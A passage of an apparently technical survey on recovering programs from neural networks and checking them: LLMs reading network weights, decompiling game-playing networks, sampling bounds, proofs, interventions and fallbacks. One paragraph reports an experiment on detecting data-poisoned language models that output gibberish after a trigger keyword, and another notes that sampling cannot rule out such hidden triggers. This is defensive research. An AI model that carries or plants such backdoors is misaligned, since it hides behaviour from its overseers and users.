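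Hayes and colleagues also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations and cause and effect. Replacing up to 30 to 40% of heads did not significantly lower the scores. They conclude from this that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of that share of heads.

The deletion results don't support such a strong conclusion. On the same questions, GPT-2 did about as well with heads deleted as with heads replaced until roughly half of them were gone, and TinyLlama until roughly a third were. If a model answers equally well without a head, its answers can't show whether the program for that head is right. Each set also had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

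The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs capture something, at least in GPT-2 and Llama. But they come from the same kind of stories that Claude Sonnet 4 was given when it wrote the programs, and a 16% increase in perplexity is a noticeable loss. A stricter test would replace only heads whose deletion harms the model. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that when replacing a few heads improved a model's answers, the benefit may have come from removing the heads rather than from the programs.

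### Reading the weights directly

A language model can also receive the target network's weights instead of a record of its behaviour. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks do by reading their weights as text. They gave it the weights of four networks trained to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Astra had no tools and could not run the networks, but it named all four games correctly.

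The set-up made this easier than it sounds. The board is a 10 × 10 grid, and five labelled input channels mark the positions of objects such as the player's piece and the obstacles. Each network has 17,253 weights, and 16,000 of them each connect one cell in one channel to the first hidden layer. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned these weights into a heatmap with three lines of Python. For Breakout, the channel for the player's piece shows a horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The weights for cells that an object never enters hardly change during training, so the heatmap roughly shows where each kind of object appeared.

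Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the original post groups quite different abilities together. Only three of its experiments used raw weights without tools, all on networks with at most 172,000 weights. In the experiments on language models, Astra wrote Python code to analyse the weights. The best-known of these was a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to get stuck in loops while reasoning. Astra, which could also run the model on practice problems, changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

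A successful repair also doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and got final scores between 51% and 58%. Astra had removed a pattern that two of the middle layers wrote into the residual stream. Opus 5.5 instead adjusted the model's output, partly by making its choice of words more random, which alone accounted for about a third of the gain. Both edits stopped many of the loops, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation of the loops is right.

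Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praised the researchers for releasing complete logs but distinguished the results they measured over many trials from those based on a few answers. The second group includes the naming of games and a test in which Astra identified the shapes drawn by three image-generating networks. Astra described all three as outlines, although the networks draw filled shapes.

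In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got correct answers for Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from a much smaller model, after 46 to 65 minutes of computing each. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) ran the same model 33 times on each of the four games, and it was right in only 50 of 132 runs. With the weights shuffled, it was right in 17 of 116, so it gets some information from the weights but is far from reliable. Astra and Opus 5.5 were right in all 12 of their runs and fell to chance when the weights were shuffled.

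### Turning a Breakout network into Python

In the same study, Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute went beyond naming the game and came closer to recovering a program, using a different Breakout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and 20,486 weights. They gave Astra and Opus 5.5 the weights and the game's rules and source code, and asked each model to translate the network into Python separately. The models could analyse the weights with code but were instructed not to run any part of the network or simulate the game.

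Opus 5.5 finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, though they may differ from it in other states. The two models also described the same strategy. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column, and nothing in the network responds to the bricks.

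In another run, Goworek and colleagues gave the two models no information about the game, and both still wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs. Both models inferred from the weights that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 also identified the ball and the paddle.

These are exact recoveries on the tested states, but the network was unusually easy to decompile because it had not been trained. Astra had written its weights directly, in a single reply, from the rules and source code of the game. Only 815 of the weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Many weights are in the hundreds, so the units they feed are either fully on or fully off. In the trained network that Goworek and colleagues give for comparison, nearly all the weights are nonzero, half of them are smaller than 0.08, and none reaches 9.

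The strategy the two models recovered also matches the design notes Astra included with the weights. Astra had in effect compiled a program into a network, as Lindner and colleagues' compiler does with RASP programs, and the decompilation reversed this. Maier interprets the written networks in the same way. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) compares them to the hand-crafted methods used before deep learning.

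The order in which the abilities appeared fits this account. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but a network it wrote scored only 31. Two months later, Astra's networks averaged 457 and its Python program scored 696. Models could therefore write the strategy as code before they could write it as weights. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model whose own networks play badly, also decompiled Astra's network without a mismatch, which suggests that going from weights to code is easier than the reverse.

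Astra and Opus 5.5 decompiled three more Breakout networks, with scores of 336, 14 and 1, though language models had written these networks too. The programs again matched the networks in every tested state, including their mistakes, so Astra and Opus 5.5 were not simply writing good Breakout players. For the best network, written by Opus 5.5, the match holds only on boards that can occur in a real game. Its decision units use weights of 3 and −3 instead of hundreds, so an impossible board can leave them partly on.

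### What weight readers miss in trained networks

Trained networks gave much poorer results. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and showed the weights to Astra, three times for each game:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid dodges bullets on its way down to a spaceship | The goal on the bottom row and the moving hazards | That the ship fires the hazards |
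| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by choosing "do nothing" | The nine holes, some of them dangerous | That "do nothing" hits the mole |
| A player on the middle row shoots up and down at targets | That the player stays on one row | That "up" and "down" fire shots, in two of three runs |

Astra clearly used information from the weights. Given a Whac-A-Mole network that had trained for less time and used only six of the nine holes, it identified exactly those six. It also correctly identified that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing in the asteroid game. But it mostly recovered where things are and not what the actions do, and a program for playing these games needs both. When the rules did not fit a familiar game, it tended to name one anyway, and it called the asteroid game Frogger all three times.

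Kundu removed the board layout. He trained networks on Atari games with the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, so that no map of the first layer could reveal the game. Opus 5.5 still identified three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts. This isn't necessarily better evidence of understanding, because published notes list what many of those bytes mean in each game. Opus 5.5 was also asked which language each of three small text models had been trained on. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, although only one of the models had been trained on English. It did much better at finding the attention heads that copy earlier text in these models, and included the right head in its answer in all 15 runs. It could use Python for this task, and Elhage and colleagues had already described how to find such heads by multiplying weight matrices.

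*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar reliance on familiar answers with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. One classifier sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of vehicle and animal pictures. Without tools, Opus 5.5 correctly noticed that the output weights form two groups, corresponding to the vehicles and the animals. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Opus 5.5 found the two groups at their new positions but named the classes from memory in the standard order, so all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

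Another classifier recognised types of land in satellite images with more than 99% accuracy. Opus 5.5 mistook it for a classifier of animal photographs and labelled the output for trees "frog", partly because a feature that responds to green favours that output. In several answers, Opus 5.5 wrote that it had not followed the calculation through the middle layers. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and notes that it may not be feasible for any reader to trace so many weights by hand in a single reply. Access to Python might therefore change the result.

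Goworek and colleagues also tested whether a reader could find hidden behaviour in a language model. They trained models with 190 million weights, some of them on poisoned data that made the model produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra received a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and could not run any code. When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs. It noticed that some rare tokens had trained vectors in only one of the models and concluded that these tokens were the trigger, but they had probably entered the training data as part of the gibberish. When the poison came at the end of training, Astra picked correctly in seven of ten runs, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Astra never found the real keyword or described what it does.

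## Testing whether a recovered program is right

The two Python translations of Astra's Breakout network matched it in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. How much this proves depends on how they chose the states and on how many wrong programs could have passed the same test. Roughly in order of strength, the available tests are:

| Test | What passing it establishes |
|---|---|
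| Agreement on a sample of inputs | Disagreements are probably rare among similar inputs |
| Agreement on every input in a finite domain | There are no disagreements in that domain |
| Formal proof | There are no disagreements in a domain that may be infinite |
| Agreement of internal steps under intervention | Changing an intermediate value has the same effect in the program and the network |

Sample tests, exhaustive checks and proofs all compare the program's outputs with the network's. Intervention tests also compare intermediate steps, but researchers usually run them on samples, so they don't replace the other tests.

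### How much a sample proves

Suppose a program disagrees with the network on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. If someone draws $n$ inputs independently, the chance that the two agree on all of them is

$$(1-\epsilon)^n \le e^{-\epsilon n}$$

This chance is at most $\delta$ once $\epsilon$ reaches $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. So if all $n$ samples match, the disagreement rate is below $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ with confidence $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence the bound is about $3/n$, which for 49,189 matches is $6\times10^{-5}$, or one state in 16,000.

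That figure assumes the game states are independent, but successive states in a game differ by a single move, so thousands of them may test the same few situations. Counting whole games is safer. If a program matches the network throughout 1,000 independent games, the two would disagree at some point in fewer than 0.3% of games, however many states the games contain.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. The email network described earlier made no mistakes on 2,000 test strings, which would put its error rate on such strings below 0.15%. It still accepted "25.net", an error the tests missed because they rarely or never produced strings of that kind.

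A search makes the problem harder, because it tries many candidates on the same records and returns one that matches. Every wrong candidate has a small chance of matching by luck. With $M$ candidates these chances add up to at most $Me^{-\epsilon n}$, and the bound on the disagreement rate becomes

$$\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

The grammar used earlier for XOR has about 7.7 million expressions with up to five operators. If a search through all of them returns one that matches 1,000 independent samples, the 95% confidence bound on its error rate is 0.019, compared with 0.003 for a program fixed in advance. Lowering the bound to 0.003 would take about 6,300 samples.

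Larger searches therefore need more samples, but not many more, because the bound depends on $M$ only through its logarithm. Allowing up to ten operators gives the grammar 23 million times as many expressions but raises the bound for 1,000 samples only to 0.036. Da Silva and Yovine's sample sizes for equivalence queries come from the same kind of calculation, with an extra term because extraction may go through many machines before one passes.

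$M$ has to include every candidate the search could have returned, even if the search stopped early. It is hard to give a useful value for $M$ when the candidates come from a language model that can write almost any Python program. The simplest remedy is to test the returned program on inputs the search did not use, which brings $M$ back to 1.

The formula search in MIPS shows why a second test is worthwhile. It stops at the first formula that matches 100 data points. With a million formulas to choose from, the bound would be 0.17 even if the points were independent. Michaud and colleagues also tested the complete program.

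### Checking every input

If the domain is small, a computer can run the program and the network on every input. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 possible input pairs, and addition of two ten-bit numbers has 1,048,576.

A finite check can sometimes cover an infinite domain. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained small networks on questions about graphs, such as whether an edge runs from $y$ to $x$. In one experiment, the formulas they extracted could depend on only four facts about two vertices: whether there is an edge in each direction, and whether each vertex is red. Any two vertices in a graph of any size have one of 16 combinations of these facts, so two such formulas that agree on all 16 agree on every graph.

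The same experiment measured how many mistakes weaker checks let through. One check compared each network with the intended rule on eight fixed graphs of four vertices. When the disagreements it found were fed back into training, it accepted all ten networks trained on the question about reversed edges, but two were wrong. Another check tested only general properties, such as never changing a yes to a no when an edge is added. Even a rule that always answers yes has these properties, and the check accepted all 20 networks trained on two questions, although 12 were wrong.

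Agreement on one domain doesn't carry over to a larger one. The formulas $(x_1-x_2)^2$ and $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ both compute XOR on all four pairs of bits, but at (2, 0) they give 4 and 2. Their difference is

$$x_1(x_1-1) + x_2(x_2-1)$$

which is zero whenever both inputs are bits, so no number of tests on bits can separate them. If the network accepts other numbers, running it at (2, 0) rules out at least one of the formulas.

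Whether this matters depends on which inputs the target can receive. If a component only ever receives 0 or 1 from the rest of its network, its formula doesn't need to be right at 2. For Astra's Breakout network, Goworek and colleagues argue from the weights that the translations hold even on boards that can't occur in the game, because the network's decision units always switch fully on or off. This argument also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

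### Proofs about programs and about networks

A proof is most valuable when a program has too many inputs to test them all. On a finite domain, an exhaustive check also ensures that the program works in every case, although Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes verification as the only approach that can.

The proof for the binary adder that MIPS recovered uses a loop invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop runs. In this invariant, the carry is 1 if both bits at the previous position were 1, or if exactly one of them was 1 and the output bit there was 0. Dafny checks that the invariant holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves it. It then verifies that the program's output equals the sum in Dafny's own ten-bit arithmetic.

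Michaud and colleagues write that the adder is correct for any binary numbers, but their published proof requires both inputs to have exactly ten bits. Running the program on all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit inputs would have established the same thing. The reasoning about the carry is the same at every position, so a definition of addition that doesn't fix the number of bits should allow a proof for all lengths.

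The proof covers only the program. The evidence that the network agrees with it is that the network made no mistakes on 65,536 test samples. If the samples were independent, the network's error rate is below $4.6\times10^{-5}$ at 95% confidence. But MIPS trains many networks and keeps one that passes, so the correction for $M$ applies here too. With 1,000 attempts, for example, the bound would be $1.5\times10^{-4}$. Since the program is always right on ten-bit numbers, the same bound applies to how often the network and the program disagree. Running the network on every pair of ten-bit numbers would take only 16 times as many samples and would show whether they ever disagree on those inputs.

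In their main experiment, Hara and Watanabe proved both connections. Their networks apply one small circuit to every object, or pair of objects, in a graph or family tree. They use a trained circuit's weights to calculate intervals certain to contain its internal values and its final score. A score of zero or more means yes. In the circuit for "has a father", the score is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one. The circuit therefore computes "there is a $y$ who is the father of $x$" for family trees of any size.

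The extracted formula is then proved equivalent to the intended rule. For most of the formulas studied, if the two disagree on some graph, they also disagree on a smaller one that contains only the few objects needed to make one of the two true, so checking all graphs up to that size is enough.

One circuit learned whether a path of at most six edges leads from $x$ to $y$. Its formula is

$$\text{Reach}_4(x,y) \;\vee\; \exists z\,[\text{Reach}_2(x,z) \wedge \text{Reach}_4(z,y)]$$

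where $\text{Reach}_k$ means a path of at most $k$ edges. The intended rule joined the two shorter paths in the opposite order, and the proof established that this makes no difference on any finite graph. Extracted formulas can start out much less readable. The one for "next to a red vertex" had 355,428 characters before simplification reduced it to a short rule.

Of 140 trained networks, 108 made no errors on the validation and test data, and Hara and Watanabe proved 96 of these correct. They found that two of the other 12 were wrong. These were supposed to recognise vertices with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges, but their formulas also required the graph to contain a vertex that isn't red. Graphs with only red vertices exposed the mistake, which the test data had missed. A third network among the 12 was correct even though the automatic checker had failed to prove it, so a failed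 proof doesn't mean that a network is wrong.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but graphics processors round their results. Rounding is unlikely to change the answer when the score is −8.4 or 15.4, but it could change the sign of a score close to zero. The method also depends on an architecture designed for it, with at most 12 hidden units per circuit and operations chosen by the researchers, so it cannot handle an ordinary language model.

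### Comparing the steps in between

A proof that a program and a network always give the same output still leaves open whether they compute it in the same way. To test this, researchers choose an intermediate value $v$ in the program and a group of activations $h$ in the network that might represent it. They run both on an input $x$, but replace $v$ and $h$ with the values they take on another input $x'$. The share of such swaps after which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

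$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,x')} \mathbb{1}\big[\,p(x;\,v \leftarrow v(x')) = t(x;\,h \leftarrow h(x'))\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the program, $t$ is the network and $N$ is the number of swaps.

For the adder, $v$ could be the carry. Suppose both bits at some position are 0 and there is no carry, so the program outputs 0. If we replace the carry with its value from a run where the two previous bits were both 1, the program outputs 1. A network that stores the carry in $h$ should change its output in the same way when $h$ is replaced with its value from that run. Ordinary tests can't check this because they never separate the carry from the inputs that produced it. Pruning connections and replacing an attention head with a program are also interventions, but they don't test whether a program's variables correspond to activations in the network.

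More than one program can have a perfect IIA on the same network, as the small XOR network from the first section showed. When Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on simple logic gates, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and a set of units. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 sub-networks that could each do those layers' job perfectly. This is weaker evidence about large networks than it seems, because those layers were only three units wide.

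Méloux and colleagues doubt that an algorithm should be rejected in favor of a simpler one just because it uses one extra unit. They suggest stricter requirements, such as accounting for every part of the network or showing that the parts left out have no effect. Sun and Toneva likewise regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-known example of two algorithms for one task is addition modulo 59, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 58. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Both learned the task perfectly, and both placed each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, with $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. According to Zhong and colleagues, the two models then combined the points for the two numbers being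 added in different ways.

The standard transformer used an algorithm that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds the two angles with identities such as

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \cos(w(a+b))$$

This requires multiplication, which attention can provide. The network with constant attention used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle $w(a+b)/2$, but it can be on either side of the centre. Absolute values remove this ambiguity, and ReLU units can compute them easily. The two algorithms give a possible answer $c$ these scores:

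| Algorithm | Score for answer $c$ |
|---|---|
| Clock | $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ |
| Pizza | $\lvert\cos(w(a-b)/2)\rvert\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$ |

Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the Pizza's extra factor shrinks when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different values of $k$. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

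"The Clock and the Pizza" distinguishes two networks trained on modular addition by measuring how much the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$, the difference between the inputs. The measure is near 0 if that difference determines the score and near 1 if it has little influence. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard transformer. With one circle isolated in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula explained 75%.

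Some of the ambiguity about mechanisms comes from recording too little of the output. A search on the networks' final answers could return `(a+b) % 59` for both with perfect fidelity, even though a search on their scores could tell them apart.

Later work disputes that the two networks use different algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP units in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. The Clock algorithm should place every pair $(a, b)$ on the rim of a circle, whereas the Pizza algorithm, which takes midpoints, should also fill the inside. Both networks produced a filled disc, and their units responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had considered characteristic of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja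 and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

This is strong evidence against the original account of the Clock network, but the two networks still differ in their measured final scores.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both networks at a higher level. The Chinese Remainder Theorem gives a way to find a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The exact method isn't available here because the modulus, 59, is prime, but McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks approximate it. Each circle narrows the answer down to numbers close together on that circle, and combining the circles singles out one number. The number of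 circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

At this level the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. A program recovered from such a network could be correct as a single line of arithmetic, as a procedure on circles, or as a sequence of operations on individual units. Anyone who claims to have recovered such a program has to specify which of these they mean.

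Sun and Toneva compare the mechanisms of two networks without identifying them. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then test whether each network's internal vectors resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If they find no difference, the networks count as equivalent. Among the networks they built from six known programs, those that sort had an average score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with those that count, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores suggest that sharing an algorithm can be a matter of degree.

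They also tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. In principle, someone could compile a recovered program into a network and compare it with the target in this way, but they did not try this.

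### When matching outputs is enough

On the pragmatic view mentioned in the first section, an explanation only has to serve its purpose, and matching outputs is enough for several purposes. Someone who wants to run the recovered adder instead of the network needs it to add correctly, whether or not it uses the network's method. A cosmologist can likewise test a formula for dark matter on new data. A program that matches a network on a large independent sample can predict the network's answers on similar inputs, and the sampling bound limits its error rate.

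A recovered program can be even less accurate if it is only used to look for a network's mistakes. The state machine extracted from the email network described it poorly, but it led to the input "25.net", and running the network once on that input confirmed the error.

If a programmer edits the carry rule in a recovered addition program, the corresponding edit to the network will work as expected only if the network also has a carry and it has the same effects there. Only intervening on the network can test this. An explanation that passes the test may be good enough for that edit, even if another explanation also passes.

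Matching outputs on a sample is a poor way to rule out rare behaviour, such as a response to a secret keyword. Showing with 95% confidence that a program and a network disagree on fewer than one input in a billion would take about three billion independent matches, and a keyword can easily appear in fewer inputs than one in a billion.

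## What to return when no exact program is found

Often there is no program to put through these tests, because the search has used up its budget without finding a match. The method must then return a fallback, and each kind gives up something that a short, exact program would have provided:

| Fallback | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| A lookup table, or a logical formula with one clause per row | Readability |
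| The best candidate so far | Exactness |
| One formula from the Pareto front | Exactness, and the other formulas that fit about as well |
| A program that still contains a learned function | An explanation of that function |
| A network with programs in place of some components | An explanation of the other components |
| A statement that the search was inconclusive | Any description of the target |

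### Exact but unreadable

Any Boolean function can be written exactly in disjunctive normal form, with one clause for each row of the truth table whose output is 1. MIPS, the method of Michaud and colleagues, returns this formula when it finds nothing shorter.

The formula can be very long. The parity of ten bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This is true of half of the 1,024 possible inputs, so the formula has 512 clauses with ten conditions each. Merging clauses can't shorten it, because a clause that left out one bit would be true for two inputs that differ only in that bit, and those inputs always have opposite parity.

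A program that reads the bits one at a time can compute parity with one line, `a = a ^ x`, where `a` starts at 0 and `x` is the next bit. In disjunctive normal form, this line has two clauses, "(a and not x) or (x and not a)". The fallback is therefore easy to read for a single step, even though it is unreadable for the whole function. MIPS fits its formulas to single steps, and it did recover running parity.

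A short program with a list of exceptions can also be exact. If a network gets the parity of ten bits wrong on three inputs, a one-line parity program and those three inputs describe it completely. The disjunctive normal form of the same function would have more than 500 clauses.

None of this helps with a component that takes in hundreds of decimal numbers, because nobody can list all its inputs. The fallback then has to be approximate.

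### The best candidate so far

The enumerative solver that Molnár tested stores the candidate that matches the most examples and returns it when the budget runs out. For example, if it searches for XOR among expressions with at most two operators from +, − and ×, no candidate matches all four rows, but $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ each match three. The solver keeps the first candidate with three matches, because a later one has to score higher to replace it. The search order therefore determines which row the returned program gets wrong.

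Partial solutions can sometimes be more useful when combined. For example, "If $x_1=0$ then $x_1+x_2$, else $x_1-x_2$" is correct on all four rows. Molnár automated this step with decision trees, which choose the conditions for using each partial program. After 100,000 programs, the solver without decision trees had matched all examples on 30 of 100 string problems and 19 of 317 bit-string problems. With decision trees and up to 24,000 candidate conditions, these numbers rose to 43 and 288.

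Molnár suspects that many of the larger trees overfit. A tree with enough conditions can act as a lookup table, with a separate case for each example.

Choosing one formula from a Pareto front has a different cost. When Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a small language model's answers to multiplication problems, $x_0x_1$ was on the front, but their selection rule returned

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right)$$

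Someone who saw only this formula could easily conclude that the model uses sines to multiply. Returning the whole front would avoid this and takes no extra search.

### Leaving part of the network in place

A program can also contain a piece of the original network. The sorting program that Huang and colleagues recovered from a transformer is readable except for one MLP, which the program runs as a learned function. In the twelve sample inputs they studied, the function selects the next number in order if one stands out. If the current number is already the largest, attention spreads over many numbers, and the function selects the end marker.

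Keeping the MLP inside an otherwise readable program is a good fallback because a person can see what goes into the MLP and what comes out. The description of the MLP is still a hypothesis based on a few samples, so proving that the program sorts correctly would also require analysing the MLP's weights.

Replacing a few components of a large model leaves most of the network unexplained. When Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads with programs, better-fitting programs did less damage, but deleting some of those heads also had little effect. The effect of replacing a component therefore needs to be compared with the effect of deleting it.

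### Replacing a language model's MLP layers

Tan and colleagues made this comparison for the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of the model's 28 MLP layers takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. The researchers compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most. They then used PySR to fit a formula to each of the 8 output numbers from 6,000 samples.

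They did this for every layer separately and ranked the layers by how much each replacement raised perplexity on Wikipedia text. They then replaced up to ten layers at once, starting with the least harmful. One control deleted the same layers. Another kept the original MLPs but compressed their inputs and outputs, to isolate the effect of compression. The unaltered model had a perplexity of 10.79, and the table shows how much each change added:

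| Layers | Formulas | Compression only | Deletion | Speed gain with formulas | Memory saved with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 158 MB (2.7%) |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 630 MB (10.7%) |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 1,103 MB (18.7%) |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 1,575 MB (26.8%) |

Deleting the layers saves as much memory as replacing them with formulas, and slightly more time, so the formulas are worthwhile only if they preserve some of what the layers do. Replacing one layer does about a fifth less damage than deleting it, and replacing seven does about a third less.

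For up to three layers, compression alone does practically the same damage as compression and formulas together. This is the main evidence that compressing the inputs and outputs, rather than fitting the formulas, causes most of the loss. The same pattern holds for most individual layers. The clearest exception is the second layer, where compression raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas by 1,981.7. The ten layers that Tan and colleagues replaced together all come from the middle of the model, where the formulas did little extra harm.

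When more layers are replaced, the formulas do better than the compressed MLPs they approximate, possibly because simple formulas are less sensitive to distortions that earlier replacements introduce in their inputs. The difference between the two columns then no longer measures how much performance is lost by approximating the MLPs with formulas.

Tan and colleagues report that the versions with one to seven replaced layers are on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among open models of similar size. Their measurements support this only up to four layers. With five replaced, the model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens per second, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. These comparisons are rough because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens.

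### How errors add up

Suppose someone replaces twenty parts of a network with programs that each match their part on 99% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all twenty match on

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

or about 82% of inputs. For all twenty to match on 99%, each would have to match on 99.95%. Without independence, the share can be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors ever coincide, to 99%, if they all fall on the same inputs.

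This calculation assumes that every part still receives its usual inputs. But an error in an early program changes the inputs to later programs, which may be less accurate on them. Some errors disappear because later parts don't depend on the affected values, but others grow.

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the errors grew. Replaced one at a time, the seven least harmful layers raise perplexity by amounts that sum to 3.2, but replacing them together raises it by 6.4. For ten layers, the figures are 4.9 and 19.7. (The single-layer figures come from a different sample of text, but this makes little difference.)

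Some of this growth occurs because perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so equal increases in loss multiply perplexity by the same factor. But the loss also rose more when layers were replaced together. Replacing seven layers at once raised it by 0.46, while the increases from replacing the same layers one at a time add up to 0.30.

Tan and colleagues suggest retraining the remaining weights after the replacement. Retraining might restore some of the model's performance, but the formulas would then be in a different network from the one they were fitted to.

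### What counts as success

Whether a method needs a fallback at all depends on how strict its acceptance rule is:

| Method | Acceptance rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS | The program performs the task with 100% accuracy | 32 of 62 tasks |
| Decompiling transformers | The program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs | 17 of 28 tasks |
| Programs for attention heads | The program has the highest IoU in the library, with no minimum | A program for all 1,664 heads |

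These results aren't comparable as success rates. The search for attention-head programs has no minimum score, so it cannot fail, and readers have to decide which scores are good enough. Huang and colleagues write that they chose their 90% threshold by common sense. A lower threshold would have produced more successes and shorter programs, because they return the shortest program that passes.

Whether a match rate counts inputs or positions matters as much as the percentage. Huang and colleagues treat an input as a mismatch if the program disagrees at any position that counted in training. If an input has 50 such positions and errors are independent, matching 90% of inputs requires agreement on 99.8% of positions. A program that agreed on 99% of positions would match only about 61% of inputs and fail.

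Whether an exact program is found can also depend on the range of inputs tested. Some of Huang and colleagues' failures became successes when they tested only the input lengths used in training, but programs recovered this way can't explain why the networks fail on longer inputs.

Requiring an exact match too early can also reject a correct program. This happened to MIPS on the task $|\text{current}|-|\text{previous}|$, where its lookup table had a few wrong entries. If MIPS had allowed for those errors, it might have found a formula that passed the final test with 100% accuracy.

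### When doing nothing looks accurate

A percentage can mislead if a trivial program would score almost as high. Du (2026), in *When Is Program Structure Required?*, measured this effect using 120 small, hidden text-editing programs as targets, each with two replacement rules. One program changes "ex" to "azw" and then "wa" to "y", so it turns "dzexa" into "dzazy". The single rule "change exa to azy" gives the same result.

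For each hidden program, Du made two tasks with six examples each. In one task, a single rule could explain all the examples. In the other, a different sixth example ruled out every single-rule program, which Du confirmed by trying them all. Du ran a search that tried shorter programs first, with ten seconds of computing time per task.

The search solved all 120 easier tasks with single-rule programs. Du then ran these programs on 3,840 random strings, 86.59% of which the hidden programs leave unchanged. The single-rule programs gave the right output for 87.19%, hardly better than a program that returns every string unchanged. On another 3,840 strings, chosen so that both hidden rules take effect, they were right on only 0.42%.

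One way to correct for this is to measure how much of the gap between the default and a perfect score a program closes:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{default accuracy}}{1-\text{default accuracy}} = \frac{0.8719-0.8659}{1-0.8659} \approx 0.04$$

The single-rule programs close about 4% of the gap. They matched all six examples, so the search worked as intended, but the examples contained too little information.

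The search found programs for 95 of the 120 harder tasks and ran out of time on the rest, which Du scored as zero. The average score was 70.26% on random strings and 40.42% on strings that trigger both rules, or about 89% and 51% for the 95 returned programs alone. These programs are clearly distinguishable from the single-rule ones on strings that trigger both rules, but barely so on random strings.

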